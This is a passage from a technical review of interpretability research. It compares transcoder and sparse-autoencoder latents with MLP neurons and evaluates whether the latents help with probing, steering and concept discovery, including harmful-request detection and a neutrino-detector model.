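Shabalin and Piotrowski did intervene in one case, addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which Feucht and colleagues had traced to 28 neurons in layer 18. A transcoder for that layer had 87 latents that write to the same part of the output as those neurons, and 63 of them were closely aligned with the neurons' output directions. Removing the contributions of all 87 reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Removing only the 63 reduced it to 75.2 per cent, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

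The paper concludes that the 24 latents are artefacts of incomplete training, but its own figures make this doubtful. Removing them in addition to the 63 closely aligned latents caused a further drop of 45 percentage points. The 24 may act as a backup that matters only once the 63 are gone.

### Retraining from a different random start

If a latent corresponds to something in the network, a second training run should find it again. As Shabalin and Piotrowski report, Paulo and Belrose had shown that SAEs trained from different random seeds disagree on most of their latents. They applied the same test to TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active latents. A latent counted as recurring if some latent in the other run had a cosine above 0.7 with it in both the encoder and the decoder. (Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that most SAE latents do recur, compared only decoder directions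 in a much narrower SAE.)

| Latents in the dictionary | Copies of neurons | Recurring latents | Recurring latents that are not copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 9,800 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 10,200 | 13,000 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 11,800 | 16,500 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 14,200 | 20,400 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 11,500 | 22,000 | 11,500 |

Around nine in ten copies recurred at every width, compared with 9 per cent of other latents in the smallest dictionary and about 1 per cent in the largest. The pattern was similar in SAEs for the MLP output of the same layer, where 83 per cent of latents that roughly matched a neuron's output direction recurred, compared with 1.2 per cent of the rest.

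The researchers conclude that widening a transcoder reveals few new stable latents, since the million-latent dictionary has only about as many stable latents as the layer has signed neurons (20,480). But the number of stable latents that aren't copies of neurons grows fivefold as the dictionary widens (last column of the table), although a user would have to find them among a million others.

A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 latents, which was trained differently, had 13,000 copies and 67,000 recurring latents, so at least 80 per cent of its recurring latents were not copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this result but do not explain it. It contradicts the statement in their abstract that only the copies have a stable counterpart in the MLP, unless that statement applies only to their TopK transcoders.

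Their last test measured how far training had moved each latent from its random start. In a TopK transcoder, the encoder directions of copies ended up nearly perpendicular to their starting directions. The other latents had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs, and many had hardly moved. This resembles the earlier finding that SAEs reconstruct well even when their decoders have to stay close to random directions. But in the JumpReLU transcoder, most latents that fired at all had moved a long way, whether or not they were copies.

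Recurrence and distance from the start are closely linked, although the paper presents the three tests as independent evidence. Suppose two latents in different runs learn the same direction, and each keeps a cosine of c with its own random start. Their cosine with each other is 1 − c², which exceeds 0.7 only if c is below 0.55. Since the values of c for latents other than copies are spread almost evenly up to 1, more than two-fifths of these latents would probably fail the recurrence test even if the part they learned were identical. Low recurrence may therefore partly reflect randomness left over from the start rather than differences in what the latents learned.

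A second TopK transcoder supports this suspicion. The code that trained it normally starts encoders with much smaller random weights, which leave less of a trace. At least half of this transcoder's 28,000 recurring latents were not copies. Other settings also differed, so the size of the starting weights may not be the whole reason.

The number of latents that copy neurons also depends on how the encoder is initialized. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders whose encoder directions started at neurons' input directions, with a little noise added. The share of encoders with a cosine above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent, while reconstruction got only slightly worse: with 32 active latents, the unexplained variance was 0.209 instead of 0.195. Very different encoders can evidently reconstruct almost equally well. A count of copies therefore reflects the transcoder and its training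 as well as the network, although it is notable that so many latents end up at neurons when they start elsewhere.

### What the other latents add

Transcoders reconstruct the MLP output better than the strongest neurons do. On Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neurons left an unexplained variance above 1, which is worse than always returning the average output. The researchers think this is because Gemma 3 rescales the MLP output afterwards. They then trained a correction, a linear map applied to the neurons' summed output:

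ŷ = W y_top + b,

where y_top is the output with only the strongest neurons kept. With this correction, the neurons still reconstructed less accurately than the transcoder, but they preserved the model's predictions better. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The result held across several models. Adding further terms to the correction improved reconstruction without improving the predictions, which suggests that part of what transcoders reconstruct has little influence on behaviour.

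The comparison favors the neurons because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear correction partly to reduce KL divergence and gave the transcoders no such adjustment. Applying the same linear map after a transcoder would make the comparison fairer. The corrected neurons also depend on additional learned weights, 6.6 million per layer in Gemma 3 4B, and the map changes the direction that each neuron writes.

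The clearest advantage of transcoders is that they have latents for very specific things. The researchers collected 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", and for each one chose the single unit in the first six layers that best detected it. They then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit. It did for 75.6 per cent of the phrases with the Gemma 3 4B transcoder and for none with the neurons.

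Single neurons in the same layers also detected these phrases, with an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for latents. But a neuron that responds to a phrase typically responds more strongly to something else. The tested layers are also the ones where copies are least common, so the two results are consistent. Transcoders seem to differ most from neurons early in the network.

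The size of the advantage varies with training. For Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder matched 21.7 per cent of the phrases and an ordinary TopK transcoder only 2.6 per cent, although the two detected the phrases about equally well. Neurons can reach a similar rate to the Matryoshka transcoder. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP into many small blocks and uses only a few for each token. It has about 92,000 neurons per layer, and those in the selectively used blocks matched 20.1 per cent of the phrases.

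Latents can also separate meanings that a neuron mixes. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active:

- one responds to "red" and to "transparent";
- one responds to colour words in general;
- one responds to words that look or sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy".

One of their TopK transcoders had two latents whose strongest examples contained only the word "red", and neither was a copy of a neuron. One latent's decoder direction was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions, with the largest weights on the "red" and "transparent" neuron (0.68) and the colour neuron (0.38). The sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder direction, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron.

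Such a combination can pick out one word even when each neuron responds to several. Suppose one neuron is 1 for "red" and "transparent", and another is 1 for "red" and "blue". A unit that computes ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1) is then 1 for "red" and 0 for the other two words. On the same prompt, however, the main latents in a publicly released transcoder were all related to single neurons, and one of them still mixed "red" with "transparent". This is a single example, and the researchers call it preliminary.

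Weak activations show the same difference on a larger scale. In one test, a language model received ten excerpts for each of two units and had to match another excerpt to one of them. It did about as well with neurons as with latents when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range. This supports the earlier suggestion that neurons score closer to latents when a test favours strong activations.

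Many of the other latents are probably related to neurons without copying any one of them. In one of the researchers' transcoders, when a latent fired, the neuron closest to it was among the 128 most active of the layer's 10,240 neurons 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. Copies were a small part of the dictionary, so most of this association must come from other latents.

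### Why another study found so few matches

Ye and colleagues had earlier reached an apparently opposite result. They compared the decoder directions of a transcoder for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B with the neurons' output directions. Only 527 of the 16,384 latents (3.2 per cent) had a cosine above 0.9 with any neuron, and 66 per cent had no cosine above 0.3. They suggested that the transcoder might have learned features that the MLP doesn't have.

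Much of the gap comes from counting differently. A third of their latents fall between the cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.9, and some of these would pass a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. They also counted latents rather than activations. If 3.2 per cent of latents fired 12 times as often as the others, as copies do in Gemma 3 4B, they would account for 28 per cent of activations. Layer 13 is halfway through the model, around where copies start to become common. The paper's formula requires a positive cosine, so it would miss a latent that copies the negative half of a neuron, whose output direction is reversed. However, their criterion ignored the encoder, which makes a match easier.

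These differences don't explain the whole gap between the two studies. Ye and colleagues found a match for 5.7 per cent of the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski, comparing only decoders at the same cosine threshold of 0.9, found matches for 56 per cent of the neurons at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with a dictionary of 32,000 latents, and for 86 per cent with 256,000. Even if Ye and colleagues missed half the matches because of their sign, a large gap would remain. The studies differ in layer, model, dictionary width and training method, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

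Ye and colleagues also checked whether some of these units were interpretable by reading the texts that activated them. They found that 23 of 50 latents with a matching neuron were interpretable, as were 20 of the 43 unmatched latents in their table, but only 9 of 50 neurons without a matching latent. In these small samples, the latents that the transcoder added were about as interpretable as those that copied neurons. This doesn't show that the MLP uses the added latents, since latents trained on random networks can also be interpretable.

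### A model whose units are known

Whether a latent should copy a neuron depends on whether the neuron is the right unit. Neurons are the right unit in the sparse transformer that Korznikov and colleagues built, at least in the sense that eight known neurons account for each MLP output, so a transcoder for such a layer ought to consist of neuron copies.

The transcoder recovered the neurons' output directions better than an SAE did, but the average cosine similarity was only about 0.7. Its reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's, even though it has to predict the output from the input, while the SAE receives the output itself. The transcoder still did better when the researchers varied the number of active latents and tried BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs, with three training runs each. With four active latents, for example, the average cosine similarity was 0.661 for the transcoder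 and 0.378 for the SAE.

Even under nearly ideal conditions, the average match is only about as close as the threshold for counting a latent as a copy in Gemma. A latent that matches no neuron may therefore be a failed copy rather than a discovery.

Shabalin and Piotrowski reached a similar conclusion without a transcoder. They trained a gated MLP to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, giving it the same design and number of neurons as the original. Only 72.6 per cent of the original neurons had a close counterpart in the imitation, and this fell to 28.2 per cent when they halved the imitation's width. The neurons with counterparts tended to be those with the largest activations.

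Another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer with 8,192. Eighty per cent of each sparse neuron's influence went to about 20 neurons in the small layer, and each neuron in the small layer received 80 per cent of its influence from about 150 sparse ones. One neuron in the small layer combined body parts that follow the word "own", verbs that follow "they" and expressions of time.

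In the small layer, the neurons are thus mixtures of the units that the layer learned to imitate. A transcoder that copied these neurons would reproduce the mixtures. If the MLPs of ordinary language models resemble the small layer, the latents in Gemma are copies of polysemantic neurons. If they resemble the sparse layer, the copies are the best part of the dictionary. The cosine between a latent and a neuron can't distinguish the two cases. A useful test would be to train a transcoder on the 1,024-neuron layer and check whether its latents match the small layer's neurons or the sparse units that those neurons mix.

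The sparse transformer is a small, five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Its neurons represent things like loud noises and the moral at the end of a story, so it can't show how a larger model stores more abstract concepts.

### Features built from groups of neurons

If the useful units are combinations of neurons, one can look for the combinations directly. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, record the MLP hidden layer on many tokens and arrange the activations in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then look for two smaller matrices such that

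A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a group of neurons with positive or negative weights. Each column of Y gives the amount of each group at one token, and its entries can't be negative. The algorithm adjusts Z and Y in turn to reduce the squared error, and keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z. Multiplying a group by W_out gives the direction that it adds to the residual stream.

Unlike in an SAE, sparsity here limits how many neurons belong to a group and does not directly limit how many groups are active at a token. The small number of groups prevents the method from simply returning the neurons. With as many groups as neurons and no negative activations, Z could be the identity and Y could be A, which would give an exact reconstruction that explains nothing. Shafran and colleagues used 100 to 400 groups for layers with thousands of neurons.

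The number of groups also affects what each group means. For example, three neurons might have activations (2, 1, 0) on "Monday" and (2, 0, 1) on "Tuesday". Two groups can reproduce both days exactly, with one for each day. Three groups can too, with one for weekdays in general and two more for what distinguishes each day. With only one group, the best available feature is a blend of the two days.

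The researchers found a real version of this example in GPT-2, where the groups for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons and each also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. For instance, amplifying the Thursday neurons raised the logit for "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered the logit for "Saturday" by 1.7. A neuron in the core would look polysemantic to anyone who expected one neuron per day, but it has a consistent role in the combination.

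Across Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small, more than three-quarters of the groups responded more to text about their described concept than to neutral text. By this measure, the groups roughly matched public SAEs for the MLP output. They did better than SAEs trained on the same activations with the same number of units, but the researchers say those small SAEs were hard to train and might improve with more tuning. The groups also steered the models' text towards their concepts more effectively than the SAE latents did.

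These results cover fewer than 500 features per layer, while the transcoders discussed above have tens or hundreds of thousands. A few hundred groups may capture common themes but miss the specific phrases that wide dictionaries capture well. The factorisation can also reach different solutions from different random starts, and Shafran and colleagues didn't compare starting methods systematically, so the doubt about recurrence applies to their groups too.

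## Whether learned latents are useful: probing, steering and finding unknown concepts

A dictionary is useful if it lets someone do something better than simpler methods can, whatever its latents correspond to inside the network. These simpler methods include a classifier on raw activations, which needs labelled examples; principal component analysis (PCA), which needs only activations; and prompting, which needs only the name of a concept.

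### Classifying texts

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. It is usually a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the activation vector's coordinates and turns it into a probability. An SAE latent also starts from a weighted sum, so logistic regression could learn the latent's encoder weights if they were the best ones for the task. With plenty of labelled examples, a single latent therefore adds little. It might help when labels are scarce or misleading, because the SAE learned the latent's direction without using labels.

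In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for this advantage in 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline appeared on a front page, or whether one sentence follows from another. All the probes used the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers. The competing probes applied logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees or a small neural network to the raw activations.

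With so many methods, an SAE probe is bound to come first on some test sets by luck. The researchers therefore simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation AUC and applies it to new data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAE probes.

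They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They reduced the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples between 5 and 95 per cent.
- They flipped up to half of the labels at random.
- In eight tasks, they changed the test texts, for example by translating them or altering the names.

SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these conditions, although the practitioner picked them for up to 40 tasks when data were scarce or unbalanced. With flipped labels or changed texts, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that the SAE probe did worse on average.

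Some latents proved too narrow when tested on the changed texts. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the sentences were translated into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase.

These results concern the residual stream, so the baseline that outperformed the latents was a classifier on all the raw coordinates, not on a few neurons. The results are compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that latents did slightly better than neurons when a probe could use only five units.

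The choice of axes also explains why researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes did slightly better than conventional ones on a single dataset. They trained the probes on the highest value that each latent, or each coordinate of the raw activations, reached anywhere in the text. This makes sense for a latent, since its peak shows whether its concept occurs at all, but little sense for a residual-stream coordinate, because the axes are more or less arbitrary.

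Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token beat conventional probes 2.2 per cent of the time. Using each latent's highest activation across all tokens raised this to 19.6 per cent. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the competing methods included a probe on raw activations that learns how much weight to give each token. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers describe a recurring pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

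### Harmful requests

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure on a task directly useful for safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They tested the probes on new datasets, harmless requests that looked harmful, and new jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals.

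A linear probe on the raw residual stream had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new kinds of request. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but generalised less well. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The researchers had expected a probe on a few latents to generalise better than the residual stream probe, because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

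The reconstruction error contained some of the missing information. When Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's performance fell by 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new requests. An error that is small on average can evidently contain information that matters on unfamiliar data.

A baseline of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement, so SAEs could at best have tied. The team would have found a near tie encouraging, but it saw the persistent gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concept. Because of this result and other groups' failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, the team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It still found SAEs helpful for discovering faults in its own data.

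Sam Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that even a perfect SAE might not do best in such a comparison. He argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which may not be true however good the concepts are. He thinks a fairer test would let a person read the latents' descriptions and remove unwanted latents. His team had done this, without using gender labels, with the classifier that confused profession with gender.

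That example is weaker evidence than it first seemed, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but maintains that few other methods could remove an unwanted concept without labelled examples of it. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of his proposal in which a language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Using the top-ranked latent instead of all eight raised the AUC on changed texts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. The change of texts had lowered the AUC by much more than this.

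### Steering a model's output

Steering a model means adding a multiple of some direction to its activations while it generates text. Adding a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, should make the model start mentioning the bridge. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate directions, each with a description, without anyone having to collect examples for them.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared such directions with other ways of controlling a model. They took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of latents in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. For each concept, they used a language model to help produce 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. They then tested how well the methods could detect the concept in other texts and make the model include it in answers to unrelated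 instructions.

A second language model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points, for example, scores 1.5. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the strength of the steering and the other half to measure the result. Averages over two layers in each model were as follows:

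| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

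LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to it. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 uses labelled examples to learn one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means, the simplest supervised method, subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it.

At most 16.5 per cent of the answers steered by SAE latents earned points on all three criteria, because any answer that does so scores at least 1 and the average was 0.165. With prompting, at least 45 per cent did. SAE latents beat the first principal component at both tasks, but that is a weak baseline, because the direction along which activations vary most may be unrelated to the concept. They also steered better than linear probes, but they did worse than difference in means at both tasks. The main comparison did not include neurons.

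Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the published descriptions were often a poor guide to what a latent detects. Even the latents chosen this way were hardly better than a classifier that only counts the words in the text, without using the model's activations. Choosing latents this way also did not improve steering. A latent's encoder may detect a concept well even if its decoder direction is poor at producing that concept. The difference between detection and steering was even clearer for the linear probe, which had one of the best scores for detection and one of the worst for steering.

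### A rebuttal with better labels

If poor descriptions caused the SAEs' low scores, better ones should raise them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the published descriptions with tags that Stack Exchange users had attached to their posts, such as "baseball". For each latent, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it fires and looked for tags that this share predicted well. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

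On several forums, steering with these latents scored close to the LoRA result from *AxBench*. Filtering for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so latents that matched a tag on the input side usually also produced the topic when amplified. This is better evidence for them than a good description alone.

The comparison with LoRA is less reliable because Jørgensen and Hansen did not fine-tune a model on the forum tags. They took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, where it covers 500 different concepts. They used only concepts for which a good latent existed, and many of these may have been easier. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts than it had in *AxBench*, and it still outperformed steering with latents. They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent, as Wu and colleagues had done.

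The rebuttal shows that the low *AxBench* score reflects bad labels as well as bad directions. But correcting the labels required thousands of tagged posts, and anyone with labelled data could also use difference in means or ReFT-r1. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run either method on the same tags. They regard prompting as a hard baseline to match because the model was trained to follow instructions, and they describe steering as controlled damage that is more useful in research than in production.

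### Dictionaries built from labels

Prompting and fine-tuning are very different from a dictionary, so an SAE's losing to them is weak evidence about the quality of its dictionary. Researchers can also build a dictionary from labels and measure how close an SAE comes to it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* does this for a task in which GPT-2 Small names the recipient of an action, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

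Each sentence has three relevant attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The researchers approximate an activation a as a sum with one vector for each attribute:

a ≈ average activation + u(recipient = Mary) + u(repeated = John) + u(order = recipient first).

The vector for "recipient = Mary" is the average activation over all sentences in which Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences. This resembles difference in means, repeated for every name. To change the recipient from Mary to Alice inside the model, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Alice's. If the model's answer changes to match and nothing else changes, the dictionary has separated the attributes.

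The labelled dictionary passed this test, so it sets a standard for SAEs. Gated and TopK SAEs came close to that standard, and some could be used to edit the attributes about as effectively. This is one of the better results for SAEs because they received no labels, whereas the dictionary was built with all the labels it needed.

The researchers claim this level of control only for SAEs trained on sentences from the task itself. Choosing those sentences gave the SAEs some help in finding the relevant variables. SAEs trained on general web text also contained interpretable latents for the task, but a person who downloads a public SAE should not expect the same control. The researchers also observed feature splitting. They compared the SAEs with labels rather than with neurons, which attention heads don't have.

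### Finding concepts that nobody has named

In all these tests, someone names the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that no one has specified. A probe for "protest" can find headlines about protests, for example, but someone must first think to look for protests.

Their main example is an earlier study of news headlines and the engagement each received. Movva, an author of both papers, and his colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text. They selected the latents that predicted engagement and had a language model describe them, using each description as a hypothesis about what attracts readers. Peng and colleagues report that this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, short word sequences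 or prompting a language model, and that people rated the hypotheses as more helpful.

It also did better than selecting embedding coordinates directly, without an SAE. This is the closest comparison here to a neuron baseline, but it is a weak one because embedding coordinates are probably no more special than residual-stream coordinates. Principal or independent components would be stronger baselines.

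Imperfect latents are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. A latent that fires on only half of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it can still suggest a hypothesis about protests. The researchers can then label every headline by whether it is about protests and test the hypothesis without using the latent again. Absorption, which leaves unpredictable gaps in when a latent fires, therefore does less harm in discovery than in a monitor that has to catch every case.

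Linear probes can also find unexpected concepts. In the headline study, the outcome has labels even though the concept doesn't, so one can train a probe to predict the outcome and read the texts on which it responds most strongly. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. An SAE latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When they ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

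Smith and colleagues found a similar fault in their data when they saw that a latent for question marks was one of the best at separating harmless requests from harmful ones. Only the harmless data contained questions. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, though they expect that reading a probe's strongest examples would have worked. They corrected such faults before comparing the methods, so the linear probe also benefited from what they learned from the SAE.

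A third case is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seems. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences, and its predictions often differed from the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. According to a majority vote of three language models, a quarter of the labels were wrong. The latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences with wrong labels. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate on those with correct labels. Logistic regression also identified sentences with wrong labels, so it would have been enough to raise the suspicion that the dataset was mislabelled.

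One real limitation of a probe as a tool for discovery is that it yields a single direction, which mixes everything that predicts the outcome. If headlines about protests and headlines about cats both attract readers, an SAE can offer a separate latent and description for each theme, while the probe's strongest examples may show only one theme or a mixture. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs have this advantage in principle.

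Neurons and principal components also provide long lists of candidates, so their comparison with latents depends on whether people can understand the items on each list. Neurons may be at a disadvantage, since Arora and colleagues recognised their neuron for sums ending in 7 only because they had sorted the sums by last digit. By contrast, Peng and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic researchers used learned latents for a last digit of 5 and for sums of roughly 40 and 50 to show how a model adds 36 and 59. The two studies used different models, and nobody has compared a team reading neurons with a team reading latents when neither knows what it is looking for.

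The closest thing to such a contest is an auditing game, in which researchers try to discover what is wrong with a model without being told. Marks, whose team ran one, says that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. This search doesn't need the model's activations, but it does need access to the training data. Peng and colleagues list other uses for SAEs, including finding what human raters reward when they compare chatbot answers. Latents showed, for example, that raters in some datasets favoured toxic answers, though Peng and colleagues report no comparison with neurons or PCA for this result.

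### A test on neutrino data

Physics offers a stricter test, because researchers can check a latent against measured quantities. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that reads pulses of light recorded by IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The transformer summarises each event in a residual-stream vector of 256 numbers, from which a small network called a head estimates the direction the neutrino came from. The SAE had 1,024 latents, with an average of 16 active, and explained 99.4% of the variance.

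To pass the test, a latent had to distinguish two kinds of event on data not used to select it, and do so again after the researchers matched the events on other properties, such as brightness and number of pulses. The best latent responds to bright, clean events, in which nearly all the pulses are fully recorded. Its AUC was 0.91 before matching and 0.79 after. Another latent responds to events made up mostly of partially recorded pulses, which are more likely to be noise. The researchers trained four SAEs from different random starts. A version of the first latent appeared in all four and passed the full test in three, while the second passed in only one.

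PCA found a similar pattern, with a tenth principal component that ran from clean events to noisy ones. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the structure is really in the activations. The SAE had separate latents for clean and noisy events, but part of this difference is automatic, because latents can't be negative and an SAE needs two of them to cover both ends of an axis. The SAE's version may still be easier to read.

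Linear probes found more than the latents did. One probe predicted whether the model's estimate of the direction would be badly wrong, with an AUC of 0.925. Others recovered 46 to 65 per cent of the variance in measures of an event's shape. No single latent passed the tests for direction error or event shape.

This only partially tests whether SAEs can discover unknown concepts. The researchers defined "clean", "bright" and "noisy" themselves and then searched for latents that matched. The SAE also produced candidates they had not specified, which varied with the direction of the event, but none passed the tests. The researchers could therefore also have trained a supervised probe for every concept that passed.

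The researchers then removed latents to see whether the direction head used them. Replacing the whole vector with its average moved the estimated direction by 56 degrees. The head hardly used the most interpretable latent, the one for bright, clean events. Removing it increased the error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated latents that fire about equally often. The head did depend on a dense latent that failed the interpretability tests. Removing that latent increased the error on clean events by 11 to 15 degrees.

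The vector contained information about event quality that the direction head did not use, so the researchers trained a second head to predict the size of the error. This head did depend on the latent for bright, clean events. When they kept the 20% of events with the smallest predicted errors, the median error was 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when they selected events by the best single detector measurement.

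The improvement is large, but little of it is due to the SAE. The new head reads all 256 numbers rather than the latents, and it was compared with a single measurement, which is a much weaker baseline than a classifier that combines several. The SAE gave the researchers a reason to build the head, but the linear probe's success at predicting errors would have been reason enough. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues say a physicist would expect the head to rely on event quality, and they treat this reliance as a check that an SAE can isolate a concept on which a prediction depends.
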